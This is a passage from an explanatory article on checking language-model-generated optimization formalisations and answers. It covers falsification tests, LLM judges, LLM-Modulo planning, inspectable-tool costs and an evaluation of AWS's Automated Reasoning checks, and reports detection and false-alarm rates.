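*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) turns this idea into a set of tests. Each number in a problem description has a role, such as a cost or a capacity, and that role implies rules the formalisation should follow. For example, more capacity should never make the best result worse, and a business with no orders to fill should have no costs if all its costs come from filling orders. If the roles are right, a formalisation that breaks such a rule is certainly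 wrong.

These tests usually miss unit errors. If a model enters one cost at ten times its real value, raising that cost still makes the result worse, as it should. Li and Hai catch some of these errors by swapping all of one product's numbers with those of another product that plays the same part in the problem. This only renames the products, so the best result should stay the same. If the formalisation multiplies one product's cost by ten, it multiplies the other product's cost after the swap, and the best result usually changes.

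Li and Hai inserted 6,947 errors into correct formalisations and measured how many the tests caught. They ran the tests once with a trusted description of each problem's full structure and once with only the information a deployed system would have.

| Inserted error | Caught with trusted structure | Caught as deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising instead of minimising, or the reverse | 100.0% | 100.0% |
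| Constraint pointing the wrong way | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| Missing part of the objective | 44.2% | 19.9% |
| One number multiplied by ten | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| Missing constraint | 42.9% | 0.0% |
| All errors, including harmless ones | 44.5% | 29.2% |

The tests rejected none of the 326 correct formalisations. But as deployed, they caught no missing constraints, which are the most common translation error in the OR-Tools programs from CP-SynC-XL. If a formalisation leaves out a capacity limit, for example, there is no limit for the tests to change.

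An older kind of test cuts a limit drastically and rejects the formalisation if the result barely changes. It caught 86.8% of missing constraints but also rejected 54.9% of correct formalisations, since a correct limit often has no effect on the best answer. These false rejections can lower accuracy. When Li and Hai used the test to filter eight candidate formalisations per problem, accuracy on one set was 29.8%, compared with 43.6% for a simple majority vote.

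The guarantee of no false alarms also depends on correct roles, which a language model extracts from the text. On one set of generated formalisations, the tests flagged 155 of the 562 that reached the right value. Only 23.2% of those flags were on formalisations with real faults, and the rest came from mislabeled roles. A more cautious version of the tests cut the 155 flags to 13, but it also cut the share of wrong formalisations caught from 27.6% to 15.9%.

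The tests are cheap enough to run every time. A full set took about 25 solver runs and 0.014 seconds per formalisation.

### Checking the answer against the original wording

A verifier can compare the returned route with the roads in the user's message. In the reversed-street example, the comparison shows that A-C-B-D-E uses a road from C to B that the user never listed. If the model had entered 3 minutes instead of 8 for the road from C to D, it would show that the route reported as 8 minutes takes 13.

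This check can show that an answer breaks a rule, but not that a better answer exists. If a needless constraint makes the solver return the legal 13-minute route, the check would accept it because the roads and the total are correct, even though a faster route exists. The verifier also has to extract the roads from the user's message independently, because if it used the solver's list, it would accept the reversed street.

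When requirements are hard to turn into code, a language model can compare them with the formalisation. *Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) uses language models for two checks. In the first, one model describes the structure of the formalisation, and another compares that description with an outline drawn from the original text. In the second, after the solver runs, one model explains the solution in everyday terms, and another looks for absurdities, such as more water leaving a reservoir than entering it.

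Using GPT-4o mini, the full system found the right value for 45% of 100 industrial problems. Accuracy fell to 29% without the structure check and to 41% without the solution check. The score depends only on the final value, so a wrong formalisation can pass by luck. Across the three problem sets that Liu and colleagues timed, each problem took about nine model calls, 5,300 to 7,400 tokens and 53 to 68 seconds.

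They also report that the checks had a precision of 83% to 93% on a test set in which 90% of the formalisations were deliberately damaged. A check that rejected everything would have had a precision of 90%, so these figures are less impressive than they look.

Li and Hai's comparison shows false alarms more clearly. They gave judges 132 altered formalisations and 60 correct ones. DeepSeek-V4-flash, voting five times on each, rejected 93.2% of the altered ones and 11.7% of the correct ones. Their solver-based tests rejected 47.7% of the altered ones and none of the correct ones. At those rates, if 100 out of 1,000 formalisations were wrong, the judge would catch about 93 of them but also reject about 105 correct ones, so more than half of its rejections would be false alarms.

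Solver-based tests and the judge work better together. A system can reject anything that fails a test and send the judge's other objections to reviewers. This combination caught 98.1% of the errors that were detectable in principle, and the false alarms went only to reviewers.

### Asking when information is missing

When a driver doesn't say which way the one-minute street between B and C runs, the system can solve the problem under each reading and see whether the answer changes. The best time is 11 minutes if the street runs from C to B or both ways, and 12 minutes if it runs only from B to C, so the model should ask. If the street took 5 minutes instead, the best route would be A-B-D-E at 12 minutes under every reading, and asking would waste the driver's time.

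AWS's service finds some missing details in a similar way. In An and colleagues' example, a senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to enter a park in low season, and a chatbot says no. Entry costs $35.75 without credits, but the park's policy lets visitors pay partly with discounted credits. A visitor who uses $15 of credits, bought for $9, pays about $35.34 in total. The solver finds that the policy neither proves nor rules out the chatbot's answer, and returns one scenario where the answer is right and one where it is wrong. A system could use these scenarios to ask whether the visitor wants to buy credits. Two Claude models had accepted the chatbot's answer.

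### Designs that build checks in

In most of the systems described so far, a model translates the problem and a solver finds the answer. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, instead propose that the language model suggest a complete plan and external verifiers test it. If a verifier finds a fault, software reports it to the model, which tries again. The system returns a plan only when every verifier of correctness accepts it, though language models may still judge style.

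In this design, experts check the verifiers' rules once for each subject area, and users help complete an unclear request once for each problem. Neither group has to correct each attempted plan.

With this kind of feedback, accuracy on block-stacking problems reached 82% within 15 rounds, while GPT-4 alone solved about a third of a set of 600. Accuracy on delivery problems reached 70%. When the researchers gave the blocks and actions misleading names, accuracy was only about 10% because the model rarely proposed a workable plan. The verifier still rejected the bad plans, so the system returned nothing instead of a wrong plan. The verifier can guarantee this only if its own rules and data are right.

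Kambhampati and colleagues also argue that language models can't verify plans themselves. In their tests, GPT-4's criticism of its own graph colourings made the results worse, because it rejected correct answers. DeepSeek-V4-flash's results suggest that newer models are much better judges, though their judgments still aren't guaranteed to be correct.

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), which builds on this design, turns an agent's written instructions into enforceable rules. Ordinary software checks them for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect. A language model judges whether the rules match the meaning of the instructions, so this check can still miss an error if the model misreads the instructions in the same way as the system that wrote the rules.

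Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *It's LIT! Reliability-Optimized LLMs with Inspectable Tools*, try to make errors easier for people to find. Their system, LIT, gives each tool a cost that reflects how reliable it is and how easily a person can trace a fault in it. A calculator costs 2, a simple statistical classifier 7, a large neural classifier 20 and the language model's own judgement 30. For Python code, the cost is

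√(lines of code) × max(packages used, 1)

A 16-line program that uses one package gets a score of 4. The model proposes up to four ways to solve a problem, scores each one, and chooses the lowest-scoring one that it predicts will be accurate.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 13 types of question. LIT's solutions were at least as easy to inspect in 61 of the 65 combinations of model and question type, and performed at least as well in 48. However, the study measured ease of inspection with the same costs that the models were told to minimise, and didn't test whether people found mistakes faster. Comparing several solutions also takes more tokens. A low cost doesn't mean that the input is right, since a calculator has a cost of 2 even if the model enters the wrong numbers.

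### A commercial service and its 99% figure

AWS sells a policy checker called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests a chatbot's answers against rules that the customer defines (AWS, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*). AWS claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in August 2025 (*Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*) and repeated the "up to 99%" figure in June 2026 (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney*).

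An and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at AWS, report a figure above 99% for what they call soundness:

soundness = 1 − (wrong statements approved / all decisions)

Three language models each translate every statement into logic, and a solver compares the translations. By default, the service approves a statement only if all three translations agree and the policy implies the statement. The table compares this setting with a single translation and with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge, using extended thinking. The test contains 1,131 valid statements and 558 others.

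| Method | Soundness | Valid statements approved | Wrong statements approved | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three translations must agree | 99.4% | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| One translation | 98.4% | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
| Claude as judge | 97.1% | 622 | 49 | 7.3% |

A service that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%. With three translations, the service approved only 14.9% of the valid statements, and about 1 in 18 of its approvals was wrong. Its accuracy across all decisions was 42.4%. Requiring agreement removed 17 wrong approvals but also 148 correct ones.

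### What to do when a check fails

Whether this much caution is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong approval does. Under the earlier decision rule, a correct approval is worth 1, a wrong one loses L, and no approval is worth 0. On this test, the judge is worth 622 − 49L in total and three-way agreement is worth 169 − 10L, so three-way agreement is better than the judge when L is above about 11.6. When L is above 16.9, approving nothing is better than either. These thresholds ignore running costs and the value of the service's explanations, and they would differ on another test.

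A system that abstains should tell the user why, since a missing road, a timeout and two conflicting translations call for different responses. It can still return something useful. For example, if a solver runs out of time while looking for the shortest tour, the system can offer the best legal tour it has found and say that a shorter one may exist.

A second method can also help if it doesn't depend on the part that failed. A different algorithm might expose a bug in the solver, but it won't help if it receives the same wrong network. If the system falls back on unaided reasoning, it should tell the user, who may otherwise assume that a solver produced the answer.

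Generated programs need limits on reuse. A developer can record the kinds and sizes of problem on which a program has passed its tests, and require new tests before using it on others. Rare failures take more tests to find. If a program fails on 20% of cases, ten random tests have an 89% chance of including at least one failure. If it fails on 1%, the chance is only about 10%.

When answers can be certified with little computation, a system can check each one instead of trusting the program because it passed earlier tests. If a shortest-path program had a bug on large networks, this check would expose it the first time the program returned a route that wasn't the shortest.
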